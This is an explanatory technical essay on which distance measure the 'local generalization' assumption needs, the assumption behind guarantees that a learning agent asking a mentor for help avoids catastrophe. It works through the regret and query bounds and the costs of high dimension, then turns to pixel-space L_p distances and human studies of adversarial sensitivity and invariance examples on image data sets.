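# Which Similarity Metric Should Local Generalization Assumptions About Catastrophe Risk Use?

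## What local generalization assumes and where distance enters the guarantee

Local generalization is an assumption in learning theory that if a supervisor has approved an action in one situation, the same action is probably safe in a similar one. This assurance weakens in proportion to how much the situations differ. Researchers have used the assumption to prove that an agent can learn to act in a dangerous environment without making fatal mistakes along the way. In these proofs, two situations count as similar if some distance between them is small. The proofs take that distance as given, so the safety guarantee depends on whether anyone can supply a good distance measure.

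*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses "catastrophe" to mean an error that nobody can repair afterwards, with examples ranging from a crashed robotic vehicle to bioterrorism. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every kind of behaviour and make up for the bad attempts later, which is impossible after a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can only guess which is which. Both papers therefore give the agent a mentor, such as a doctor overseeing a surgical robot, whom it can ask which action to take in its present state.

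### The setting

At each of T time steps, the agent observes a state s, a list of n numbers encoding its situation, and either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and answers a query in state s with the action π^m(s). The mentor may be imperfect, but in the conference paper Plaut and colleagues assume that its chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some positive number. They suggest that people should perhaps avoid any high-stakes application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

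The payoff μ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at this step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the agent's overall chance of getting through. This needs no assumption that the steps are independent, because each factor is already conditional on survival so far. (The payoffs may also change from one step to the next, so the papers write μ_t. The subscript makes no difference to what follows.)

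The agent never sees a payoff, because in the real world we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, and it should become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero as T grows. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the mentor. Additive regret is the mentor's payoff minus the agent's, summed over all steps. Multiplicative regret is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's.

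Ordinary learning theory requires only that the *average* regret per step go to zero, which is far too weak here. In an invented example, an agent that gives up 0.0001 in payoff at each of 10,000 steps, against a perfect mentor, survives all of them with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Plaut and his co-authors therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as runs get longer. Under an optimal mentor, the total can only rise during a run, but an agent that is going to act for longer sets a stricter threshold from the start and has a smaller total over the whole run.

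### The inequality

The assumption itself is one line. For some constant L > 0 and for all states s and s',

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s'))| ≤ L · d(s, s').

Here s is the agent's current state, and s' is a state in which it has already asked for help. Then μ(s, π^m(s)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes the action the mentor would choose in s, and μ(s, π^m(s')) is the chance if it reuses in s the action the mentor chose in s'. Both payoffs are for state s and differ only in where the action comes from. On the right, d(s, s') is the distance between the two states, and L converts distance into probability. Both papers use straight-line (Euclidean) distance for d, and the journal version notes that a more general metric space would also work.

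The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor may safely ignore a 3 mm spot, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density and location is probably safe too. With an invented L of 0.2 per millimetre, reusing the advice would raise the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.02.

If the mentor would take the same action in both states, the left side is zero and the inequality holds whatever the payoffs are. If the mentor would act differently in two nearby states, the inequality requires that using one state's action in the other give almost the same payoff as the mentor's choice there. For example, a mentor who says "ignore" at 3.00 mm and "biopsy" at 3.01 mm satisfies it only if ignoring the 3.01 mm spot is almost as safe as the biopsy. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so any two states at least 1/L apart satisfy the inequality automatically.

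The inequality contains the world's payoffs and the mentor's policy, but nothing about the agent, such as its neural network's weights, its internal representations, or how the network classifies s or s'. The inequality's truth doesn't depend on whether the network treats two states as utterly different or fails to tell them apart. The agent's own behaviour enters through the algorithm that uses the inequality.

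### Metrics, norms and two kinds of adversarial example

A metric assigns a non-negative distance to every pair of points. The distance is zero exactly when the points are identical, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that distinct points may also be at distance zero. If d is a pseudometric and d(s, s') = 0, the right side of the inequality is zero, so the mentor's action for s' must be *exactly* as safe in s as the mentor's action for s. A pseudometric that puts too many distinct states at distance zero from each other therefore makes the assumption very strong.

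For raw inputs such as images, the common distances come from L_p norms. The L_p norm of the difference between two images is (Σ|x_i|^p)^(1/p), where x_i is the change in pixel i. Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. The L_∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, and the "L_0 norm" (not strictly a norm) is the number of pixels that changed. An L_p ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within distance ε of it. Which of two images is nearer to a third can depend on the norm. In a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, flipping 20 pixels from black to white gives an L_0 distance of 20 and an L_2 distance of about 4.5. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L_0 distance of 784 and an L_2 distance of 2.8.

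Image classifiers fail under small changes in two opposite ways. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define both in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, considering changes of norm at most ε to an input that the network classifies correctly.

- A *sensitivity example* is a changed input to which the network gives a different answer although the human label, the class that competent people would assign, stays the same. Imagine a handwritten 3 with a faint haze over it: people still read a 3, and the network now answers 8. This is what most people mean by an adversarial example.
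- An *invariance example* is a changed input with a different human label to which the network gives the same answer as before. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to only 20 pixels, while overly invariant networks go on answering 3.

The formal definition of a sensitivity example mentions only the network's answer and the norm. It relies on the background assumption that no change smaller than ε alters the human label, and invariance examples are the cases where this assumption fails. The definitions of both kinds of example depend on the network's answer, which has no counterpart in the local generalization inequality.

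### The algorithm and its familiarity check

In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues build the safe agent on a "default" algorithm, which can be any standard learner that imitates the mentor well when catastrophe is impossible. They add a test for unfamiliar states. The agent keeps a list X, initially empty, of the states where this test made it ask the mentor, along with the mentor's answers.

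1. The agent observes the present state s.
2. The default algorithm proposes an action a. It also decides, independently of any danger, whether it would like a query for its own training.
3. The agent looks through X for states in which the mentor chose this same action a, and computes the distance from s to the nearest of them.
4. If that distance exceeds a threshold ε, or if X holds no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action that the mentor names and adds the pair to X.
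5. Otherwise it takes action a. If the default algorithm wanted a training query, the agent makes one, but the answer does not change the action and does not go into X.

Step 3, the familiarity check, tests whether the mentor has approved the *same* action in a state near this one. With invented numbers again, let ε be 0.2 mm, and let X hold a 3.0 mm spot with the answer "ignore" and a 4.0 mm spot with the answer "biopsy". A 3.1 mm spot arrives. If the default algorithm proposes "ignore", the nearest spot with that answer is 0.1 mm away, so the agent acts. If it proposes "biopsy", the nearest spot with that answer is 0.9 mm away, so the agent asks, even though it has seen a nearly identical spot.

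The distance appears only in this comparison. The agent needs to know the nearest-neighbour distance, but not L or the coordinates in which its states are written. The authors therefore claim that it is enough for some suitable encoding of the states to exist. They require the agent to compute the distance perfectly, which they list as a limitation.

### The bounds on regret and queries

The safety half of the proof is short. Consider any single step. If the agent asks, it takes the mentor's action and loses nothing. If it does not ask, then the mentor chose the proposed action in some state s' within ε of the present one, and by local generalization the agent's payoff is at most Lε below the mentor's. So no step ever costs more than Lε. Steps on which the default algorithm proposes the mentor's own action cost nothing at all, which leaves only its mistakes to count. With R as a bound on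 their expected number, Theorem 5 of the paper gives

additive regret ≤ L · ε · R.

The multiplicative regret is at most the same quantity divided by the smallest possible payoff, provided this is above zero.

R comes from standard learning theory, where regret compares a learner with the best policy in a known class. The class is assumed to contain the mentor's policy, which by definition never disagrees with the mentor, so the learner's regret is its expected number of disagreements. R is larger for richer classes of policies and smaller if the default algorithm gets more training queries. It does not depend on the distance between states. The bound is also slightly loose, because R includes mistaken proposals that the familiarity check catches before they do harm. For example, with invented values of 50 mistakes, L = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the total regret is at most 0.1.

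A tiny ε would make the regret as small as one likes, and the price is more questions. Theorem 5 bounds the expected number of queries by a quantity of the order of

k + R + |A| · E[diam^n] / ε^n,

where k is the default algorithm's budget for training queries, |A| is the number of actions, diam is the largest distance between any two states that the agent meets, and n is the number of dimensions.

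The last term comes from a packing argument. The familiarity check sometimes forces a query even though the default algorithm has proposed the right action. Among the states where this happens, any two with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the later one would have passed the check. An n-dimensional region can hold only about (diam/ε)^n points at that spacing. This is closely related to the covering number, the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover all the states that can occur. In the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues warn against the simpler claim that *all* the states on the list are this far apart, which is false because a wrong proposal can trigger a query right beside an old one. The bound on mistakes applies here too, and limits such cases to about R.

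Halving ε thus halves the regret bound and multiplies the last term of the query bound by 2^n. The journal paper sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) to balance the two. R then grows roughly like T^(1/(2n+2)), but ε shrinks faster, so the regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)) up to a logarithmic factor. The number of queries grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, but only barely when n is large, as the authors note. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 queries in one dimension and about 534,000 in ten.

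Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour cannot depend on them. The same run therefore satisfies the regret bounds for every payoff function that meets the local generalization condition with that mentor. Plaut and colleagues use this fact in their final result, where the agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in an environment where its actions determine the next state and some moves are irreversible. The assumption is then that reusing the mentor's action from s' in s shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between s and s'. Under this condition, the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than T.

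### How the assumption relates to Lipschitz continuity

Local generalization is related to Lipschitz continuity. Payoffs are L-Lipschitz if, for every fixed action a, |μ(s, a) − μ(s', a)| ≤ L · d(s, s'), which means that the same action has similar risks in similar states. That condition does not involve a mentor, whereas local generalization keeps the state fixed and compares two of the mentor's actions.

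For an *optimal* mentor, one who always picks the safest action, L-Lipschitz payoffs imply local generalization with constant 2L. This is Proposition E.1 of the conference paper, and its proof uses the Lipschitz bound twice. Start with the mentor's action for s', taken in s:

- μ(s, π^m(s')) ≥ μ(s', π^m(s')) − L·d(s, s'), by the Lipschitz bound, moving from s to s' with the action fixed;
- μ(s', π^m(s')) ≥ μ(s', π^m(s)), because the mentor's action is the best one in s';
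- μ(s', π^m(s)) ≥ μ(s, π^m(s)) − L·d(s, s'), by the Lipschitz bound again, moving back to s.

Reusing the advice from s' in s therefore does worse than π^m(s) by at most 2L·d(s, s'). It cannot do better, because π^m(s) is already the best action in s, so the same bound holds for the absolute difference.

Without an optimal mentor, Lipschitz payoffs do not guarantee local generalization. Suppose that states lie on a line, that action 0 is perfectly safe everywhere and action 1 carries a 50% risk everywhere, and that a careless mentor switches from action 0 to action 1 at some point. The payoffs do not vary with the state, so they are Lipschitz with constant 0. But two states on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close while the payoffs of the mentor's two actions differ by 0.5, so no finite L satisfies local generalization. Nor does local generalization imply Lipschitz payoffs, since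 a mentor who takes the same action everywhere satisfies it trivially, however sharply the payoffs change between states.

Without a mentor, only the Lipschitz version is available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can follow a previously learned policy or abstain, which is always safe. They assume Lipschitz rewards and measure unfamiliarity as the distance from a single reference point where the learned policy is known to do well. The argument still relies on similarity, and the regret bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

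### What happens without it

Theorem E.2 of the conference paper shows that no algorithm can do without the assumption, even in a setting that is otherwise very easy. States are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the mentor takes action 1 inside some subinterval and action 0 outside it. Standard learners handle this class of policies well.

Plaut and colleagues divide the line into equal sections and pick one at random where the mentor takes action 1 instead of action 0. Matching the mentor's action is safe, and any other action is certain catastrophe. If the agent may ask 100 questions in a million steps, the construction uses 10,000 sections. The agent then has at most a 1% chance of asking in the special section, but it passes through each section about 100 times. If it plays action 0 in every section it has not asked about, it will almost certainly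 cause a catastrophe in the special section, and if it ever tries action 1 in a section it has not asked about, that section is almost certainly an ordinary one, where action 1 is catastrophic. As the number of steps T grows, the probability of catastrophe tends to 1 for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T. The construction violates local generalization at the edges of the special section, where two states can be arbitrarily close together even though the mentor's action for one is catastrophic in the other.

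Local generalization is not enough by itself either. Theorem 4.1 of the same paper keeps the assumption but allows an arbitrarily complex mentor policy, in which the right action switches independently from section to section. Near each switch both actions are almost equally safe, as the inequality requires, but the agent guesses wrong about half the time and the small losses add up. In the worst case, an agent that asks too rarely is then nearly sure to end in catastrophe, even if the mentor never errs. The positive result needs both a learnable mentor, to keep R small, and a distance under which the mentor's advice carries over.

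Theorem E.2 proves that the agent needs something to connect the states it has asked about with those it has not, but it does not prove that only local generalization can do this. The authors name Bayesian inference, in which the agent would reason from a prior belief over possible environments, as another candidate. They avoided it because the computations become intractable in complex environments, whereas local generalization requires the agent only to compute distances.

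## What a distance must do to make the guarantee useful

The regret and query bounds that Plaut and colleagues prove lead to three requirements for the distance between states:

- Local generalization has to hold with a moderate L, because each mistake can cost the agent up to L · ε.
- A small number of balls of radius ε has to cover the states that occur. Otherwise new states keep failing the familiarity check and the agent never stops asking.
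- The agent has to be able to compute the distance when it acts, before it has asked the mentor about the present state.

Whether L is moderate depends on the unit of distance. Measuring spots on an X-ray in micrometres instead of millimetres multiplies every distance by 1,000. An L of 0.2 per millimetre becomes 0.0002 per micrometre, but the diameter of the set of states also grows by a factor of 1,000, and if ε keeps the same numerical value, the last term of the query bound grows by a factor of 1,000^n. Rescaling therefore leaves the product of L and the diameter unchanged, and this product limits how much payoff the agent could lose by reusing advice from any state in any other.

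Taken literally, Plaut and colleagues ask for very little when they require only that *some* suitable encoding of the states exist.

### Two trivial distances

If any two distinct states are at distance 1, then L = 1 works for every mentor and every payoff function, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But with ε below 1, a state counts as familiar only if the agent has already asked about that exact state. Plaut and colleagues point out that the exact same state never appears twice in the real world, so the agent would ask at every step. With ε at 1 or more, one approval of an action in any state makes that action familiar in all states, and the bound allows every mistake to make catastrophe certain.

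The theorems use Euclidean distance in a fixed number of dimensions, where many points cannot all be at distance 1 from each other. But the journal paper assumes that the possible states are countable, so we can number them and use each state's number as its encoding. Distinct states are then at least 1 apart on a line, and L = 1 still works. However, a run through T different states then has a diameter of at least T − 1, which pushes the query bound above T.

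Treating all distinct states as unrelated is reasonable when there are few states. Plaut and colleagues discuss two earlier works on asking for help, Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019). Both assume a finite number of states and need no similarity metric, because the agent can eventually ask about every state. Their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states.

Now let the distance be 0 if the mentor would take the same action in both states, and 1 otherwise. This is a pseudometric. If the actions agree, both sides of the inequality are 0, and if they differ, the left side is at most 1, so L = 1 works again. With ε below 1, a proposed action passes the familiarity check only if the mentor would choose it in the present state and the list already contains an example of it. The agent therefore asks a question whenever its proposal is wrong, and at most once per action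 when its proposal is right. It loses no payoff, and its expected number of questions is at most k + R + |A|, where k is the training budget, R bounds the expected number of wrong proposals and |A| is the number of actions.

The agent cannot compute this distance without knowing what the mentor would do in the present state, which is what it was going to ask. It can compute the distance only after it has already used the query.

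Applying the same distance to Theorem E.2, the impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues, gives a counterexample to a literal reading of their claim. In the theorem's construction, one hidden section of a line requires a different action from the rest, and any mismatch with the mentor is fatal. If each state is encoded as 1 inside the hidden section and 0 outside it, local generalization holds with L = 1, in one dimension and with a diameter of 1. The theorem proves that any algorithm that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on this problem. Both results hold because the algorithms in the theorem observe only a position on the line and cannot compute distances in the new encoding. The existence of a suitable encoding therefore guarantees nothing by itself. The other two requirements, that few balls cover the states and that the agent can compute the distance, give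 the assumption its content.

### The X-ray example with numbers

Plaut and colleagues give a less artificial example involving X-rays. They concede that local generalization may fail if the encoding uses plain size and the risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm, but say that a more nuanced encoding would treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as dissimilar.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a scanner records the sizes of spots from 0 to 10 mm in steps of 0.1 mm. A biopsy avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 at every size. Ignoring the spot avoids catastrophe with probability 1 up to 3.0 mm and 0.79 above that. The mentor therefore ignores spots up to 3.0 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones. If the agent reuses the 3.0 mm advice for a 3.1 mm spot, it loses 0.99 − 0.79 = 0.20 in payoff over a distance of 0.1 mm, so L must be at least 2 per millimetre. If the scanner used steps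 of 0.01 mm, L would have to be at least 20 per millimetre, and with a continuous scale no finite L would work.

The advice "ignore" will carry over to a 3.1 mm spot unless ε is below 0.1 mm. With ε that small, each recorded size becomes familiar only after the agent has asked about it, which can take 101 questions. That is manageable for one measurement, but ten such measurements per patient would give about 10^20 combinations.

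Another encoding adds 1 to every size above 3 mm. The 3.1 mm spot becomes 4.1, which is 1.1 away from the 3.0 mm spot, so an L of 0.18 is enough. The agent can use an ε just below 1 without applying any advice across the threshold, and 11 questions cover the whole scale. But the designer of this encoding had to know that the mentor's action changes at 3 mm. Anyone who knows that needs only two answers from the mentor, one from each side of the threshold, to have the complete policy.

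A designer who knew only that the threshold was between 2 and 4 mm could still stretch that part of the scale tenfold.

| Encoding of size | What the designer must know | Smallest L | Questions to cover the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain millimetres | nothing | 2 | 101 |
| 2 to 4 mm stretched tenfold | the threshold is between 2 and 4 mm | 0.2 | 29 |
| 1 added above 3 mm | the threshold is at 3 mm | 0.18 | 11 |

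The question counts use an ε just below 0.1 for plain millimetres and just below 1 for the other two encodings, and they exclude questions that wrong proposals trigger. Partial knowledge of where the danger lies thus gives part of the saving in questions. This is probably the best case for the paper's position, because a radiologist may well know which range of sizes is delicate without being able to state the rule. But the assumption that a good encoding exists does not supply that knowledge.

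### The price of dimension

Even a distance with a moderate L can require far too many questions. The journal paper's figure of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions means that the agent asks on a share of about T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps. For a run of a billion steps, ignoring constants and choosing units in which the diameter is 1, this gives:

| Dimensions n | ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) | Share of steps with a question | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
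|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 3% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 39% | 10^22 |
| 3,072 | 0.993 | 99.7% | 10^6,146 |

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, since each pixel has three brightness values. For such images the agent asks the mentor at almost every step. This is the actual query rate and not just an upper bound, because the algorithm requests training queries at random with probability k/T per step, which is 99.7% at the recommended k.

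The familiarity check does almost nothing in this case. No two states are more than 1 apart, and any two within 0.993 count as similar, so nearly every image counts as similar to nearly every other. A designer could choose a smaller ε, but at ε = 0.5 the term 1/ε^n has 925 digits. The bound is below a billion forced queries only if ε is within 1% of the full diameter. The possible loss per mistake is then about L times the diameter, which is small only if the advice for any image would be nearly harmless for any other.

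The omitted factors weaken the guarantee further. With the logarithm included, the regret bound is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)) · log T, which rises with T until the natural logarithm of T reaches 2n + 2. This takes about 400 steps in two dimensions, 3.6 billion in ten and 10^2,669 in 3,072. The packing argument also adds a constant that depends on n, which the usual notation hides. Calculated from the paper's proof, this constant is 3 for n = 2, about 1,100 for n = 10 and about 10^1,003 for n = 3,072.

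Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in a setting where the agent can recover from every error, so the exponent is not due to catastrophe.

However, n can overstate the difficulty. The proof puts all the observed states inside one large ball and counts how many well-separated points fit in it. If the states that occur fill only a thin part of the space, fewer balls may cover them. The trivial distance based on the mentor's actions is an extreme case, since it needs one ball per action no matter how many pixels the image has. The covering number therefore has to be small, and the number of coordinates matters only because it is often the only way to bound the covering number.

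The paper also suggests giving the agent a data set at the start, so that it would not have to cover the entire space with queries to the mentor. This would avoid many queries during the run, but under the same familiarity check, each new state would still need an example within ε of it. The data set would therefore have to cover whatever part of the space the queries no longer did.

### Checking only whether a state is familiar

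Plaut and colleagues accept that a suitable encoding may be hard to construct, but they argue that the agent needs only a "nearest-neighbor distance oracle", a procedure that returns the distance from the current state to the closest stored state with the proposed action. They consider detecting that a state is unfamiliar far from trivial, but still easier than building the encoding.

If the oracle returns numerical distances, the saving is smaller than it looks. Early in a run, the list may contain only one state with a given answer, so the nearest-neighbour distance is the distance between two states. The designer doesn't know in advance which states will be on the list, and so needs a procedure that works for any pair. For points in Euclidean space, the distances between all pairs determine the coordinates up to rotation, reflection and translation, so the encoding can be recovered from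 any procedure that gets every distance right.

But the algorithm does not need the number. It compares the distance with ε and uses only the outcome, yes or no. The proof can also do without the rest of the metric. Replace "within distance ε" with any relation of similarity that has two properties:

- If s' is similar to s, using the mentor's action from s' in s costs at most δ.
- Among the states that share a mentor action, the agent can meet at most N in a row that are each dissimilar to all the earlier ones in the row.

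The journal paper's argument then gives additive regret of at most δ · R and on the order of k + R + |A| · N questions. It requires much less than a metric, since it does not use the triangle inequality or depend on *how* dissimilar two dissimilar states are.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a yes-or-no similarity of this kind, but for outcomes and their rewards rather than states and a mentor's advice. Outcomes fall into the cells of a known partition. Rewards are constant within a cell and independent between cells, so an agent generalizes perfectly inside each cell and not at all beyond it. The authors consider it unlikely that this ever holds exactly, and they connect it to a more plausible picture of outcomes clustered by similarity. Both trivial distances also define partitions. One puts each state in its own cell, and the other has one cell for each of the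 mentor's actions.

In the X-ray example, a designer who knows that the threshold lies between 2 and 4 mm can treat all sizes below 2 mm as similar to each other, all sizes above 4 mm as similar to each other, and each recorded size in between as similar only to itself. Then advice about a spot on one side of the threshold is never applied to a spot on the other side, wherever in that range the threshold is, and 23 questions cover the scale. The designer does not need to decide how far a 1 mm spot is from a 5 mm spot. A check like this can also deliberately err toward calling states unfamiliar, because that only leads to more questions, whereas wrongly calling a state familiar can be unsafe.

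So the paper is right that detecting unfamiliarity is easier than building an encoding, but detection can still be impossible. The check has to flag inputs as unfamiliar wherever a wrong proposal would be harmful, so in the construction of Theorem E.2 it must separate the hidden section from its surroundings. If someone could design such a check without knowing where the section was, and it needed few questions, the agent could use it to avoid catastrophe, which the theorem rules out.

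A single yes-or-no check also gives a weaker guarantee than the published one. The total regret in the theorem goes to zero only because ε shrinks faster than R grows. With a fixed δ above zero, the bound δ · R grows as runs get longer. This may be acceptable for one run of known length, if δ is small enough. To recover the theorem, the designer needs stricter checks for longer runs. A complete family of checks, one for each ε, is equivalent to a distance, because the distance between two states can be defined as the smallest ε at which they pass.

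Some algorithms need the coordinates themselves. In an appendix to the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues describe one for states on a line. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, reuses the answer for later states in the same interval, and cuts an interval in half after using it often enough. It can handle a mentor whose action switches at an unknown threshold even if an adversary picks every state, which is a hard case for standard online learning. Such an algorithm can't make its intervals finer with only a single yes-or-no check.

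The obvious practical substitute for the familiarity check is an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those a model has seen before. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard detectors measure distance in a space where local generalization holds.

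## Distances between raw inputs: L_p balls in pixel space

The simplest distance that a familiarity check could use is an L_p norm of the difference between two raw inputs, such as two images. Researchers have used these distances to define adversarial examples for more than a decade, and some have also asked people what the changed images show. Their results are directly relevant to local generalization because a person who names what is in an image has the same role as the mentor.

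### What speaks for pixel distance

A designer can fix pixel distance before the agent sees any data, and later training does not change it. The agent can compute it exactly, with one subtraction per brightness value, so it meets Plaut and colleagues' requirement for perfect distances. For p ≥ 1, it is also a true metric.

The L_p distance between raw images does not depend on a neural network that someone could fool. By the triangle inequality, changing an image by δ changes its distance to every stored image by at most δ. Suppose someone alters a picture of a stop sign by 0.03, and a driving agent's network now proposes "drive on". The familiarity check finds the nearest stored scene in which the mentor said "drive on". If that scene was 0.5 away from the original picture, it is still at least 0.47 away from the altered one. This is above a threshold of 0.1, so the agent asks for help.

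Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, agrees that norms are convenient to implement and study mathematically. He judges them by how well they propagate labels, meaning whether an image close to a labelled one should have the same label. Local generalization requires the same property of a metric, with the mentor's action in place of the label.

### How far apart differently labelled images are

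Some measurements from 2020 suggest that pixel distance meets this demand. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, studied four collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using an exact search and the L_∞ distance. They then did the same for every test image, again searching among the training images. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the smallest distances were:

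| Data set | Usual size of adversarial change | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 4.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 10.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 5.6 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. For Restricted ImageNet, Yang et al. excluded three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

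The last column converts each separation into the minimum L that local generalization would require. Suppose the agent's action is to name an image's class, and the right name is perfectly safe while a wrong one means certain catastrophe. Two differently labelled images at distance d then require an L of at least 1/d. The resulting values are moderate. On CIFAR-10, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 would never give a test image the label of a training image from a different class.

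Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated, which some earlier researchers had doubted. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest f_i.

- If x belongs to class y, then f_y(x) is 0 and every other f_i(x) is at least 2.
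- Moving x by less than r changes each f_i by less than 1, by the triangle inequality.
- Therefore f_y stays below 1, every other f_i stays above 1, and the classifier still answers y.

The functions f_i are Lipschitz with constant 1/r, and the classifier labels every image in the distribution correctly and assigns the same label throughout the ball of radius r around it. Setting r to half the separation gives 0.37 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10.

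The networks the team trained in the usual ways fell far short of this. On CIFAR-10, the best one withstood attacks of size 0.031 on only 52% of test images. But when the team trained networks on the test images too, robust accuracy rose to 99.99%. They concluded that the shortfall came from the training methods and not the data.

These results cover only the labels of the sampled images. The theorem treats the original label as correct throughout the ball, but nobody in the study asked people about the images in between. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap between their theorem, which covers every image the distribution could produce, and their measurements, which cover only the images in the data sets. In a larger sample, differently labelled images might come much closer to each other. They argue that such pairs are rare enough not to show up in the test sets.

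Images of the same class can also be far apart even when the separation between classes is large. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. If every pixel were exactly black or white, the L_∞ distance between any two different images would be exactly 1, whatever they showed. Pixel distance would then be the trivial distance, under which every new image is unfamiliar, and any labelling, even a random one, would count as well separated.

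### Small changes that turn one digit into another

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance examples, which are images that differ in content but get the same output from a classifier. It put no limit on the pixel distance between them. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output, and they divided that output into 1,000 class scores and a remainder not used for classification. When they combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another, the resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

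In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues then looked for such examples inside L_p balls. They illustrated the danger with a classifier that gives every image the same answer. It has no sensitivity examples, but it misses every change in the human label.

Tramèr and colleagues extended these experiments on MNIST in 2020. To alter a digit, their algorithm slightly shifts and rotates every training digit with a different label and picks the result closest to the original. It then changes the original towards this target, within the permitted distance. One author also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unchanged. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original.

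| Permitted change | Made by | Share of digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 (about 26 pixels in successful cases) | algorithm | 55% |
| L_∞, ε = 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| L_∞, ε = 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L_∞, ε = 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| L_∞, ε = 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The evaluators were reliable on unchanged digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 out of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The samples of changed digits are small. The 88% is the share of digits that a person can turn into another digit within a distance of 0.4, not a measure of how often such images occur naturally. The experiment also did not test changes of 0.1, the usual size in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

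These rates describe the mentor's side of the inequality and don't depend on any neural network. They raise the L that the inequality needs. If a wrong label is certain to be catastrophic, two digits 0.3 apart with different human labels require an L of at least 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the unchanged data set.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the changed digits to several classifiers. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), is proven to give the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits after any L_∞ change of up to 0.4. Across all 100 automated examples with ε = 0.4, it returned the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels on only about 60% (the paper's introduction gives 60% and its results section 63%). On the handmade examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

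The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same answer even on images where the answer should change. Training for robustness made this problem worse. Of the images that people relabelled at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label for 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it for none.

A familiarity check based on L_∞ with a threshold of 0.4 would have the same weakness. If the mentor has labeled an image as a 3 and someone changes it into a 5 within that distance, the agent may still call it a 3 without asking the mentor.

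### Why separated data sets can have label-changing balls

The changed digits are not in the data set. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large MNIST might contain none of their examples. Their algorithm found nearby targets partly because it could shift and rotate other digits, producing images that centring and straightening keep out of MNIST.

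The results at ε = 0.3 are the clearest case. Half the separation on MNIST is 0.37, so balls of radius 0.3 around differently labelled digits do not overlap. A classifier can therefore give each ball a single label without contradicting the label of any image in the data set, and Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that constructs such a classifier. It is accurate and robust by the formal definition, but people see a different digit in some of the images inside these balls, and each of those images is an invariance example for the classifier.

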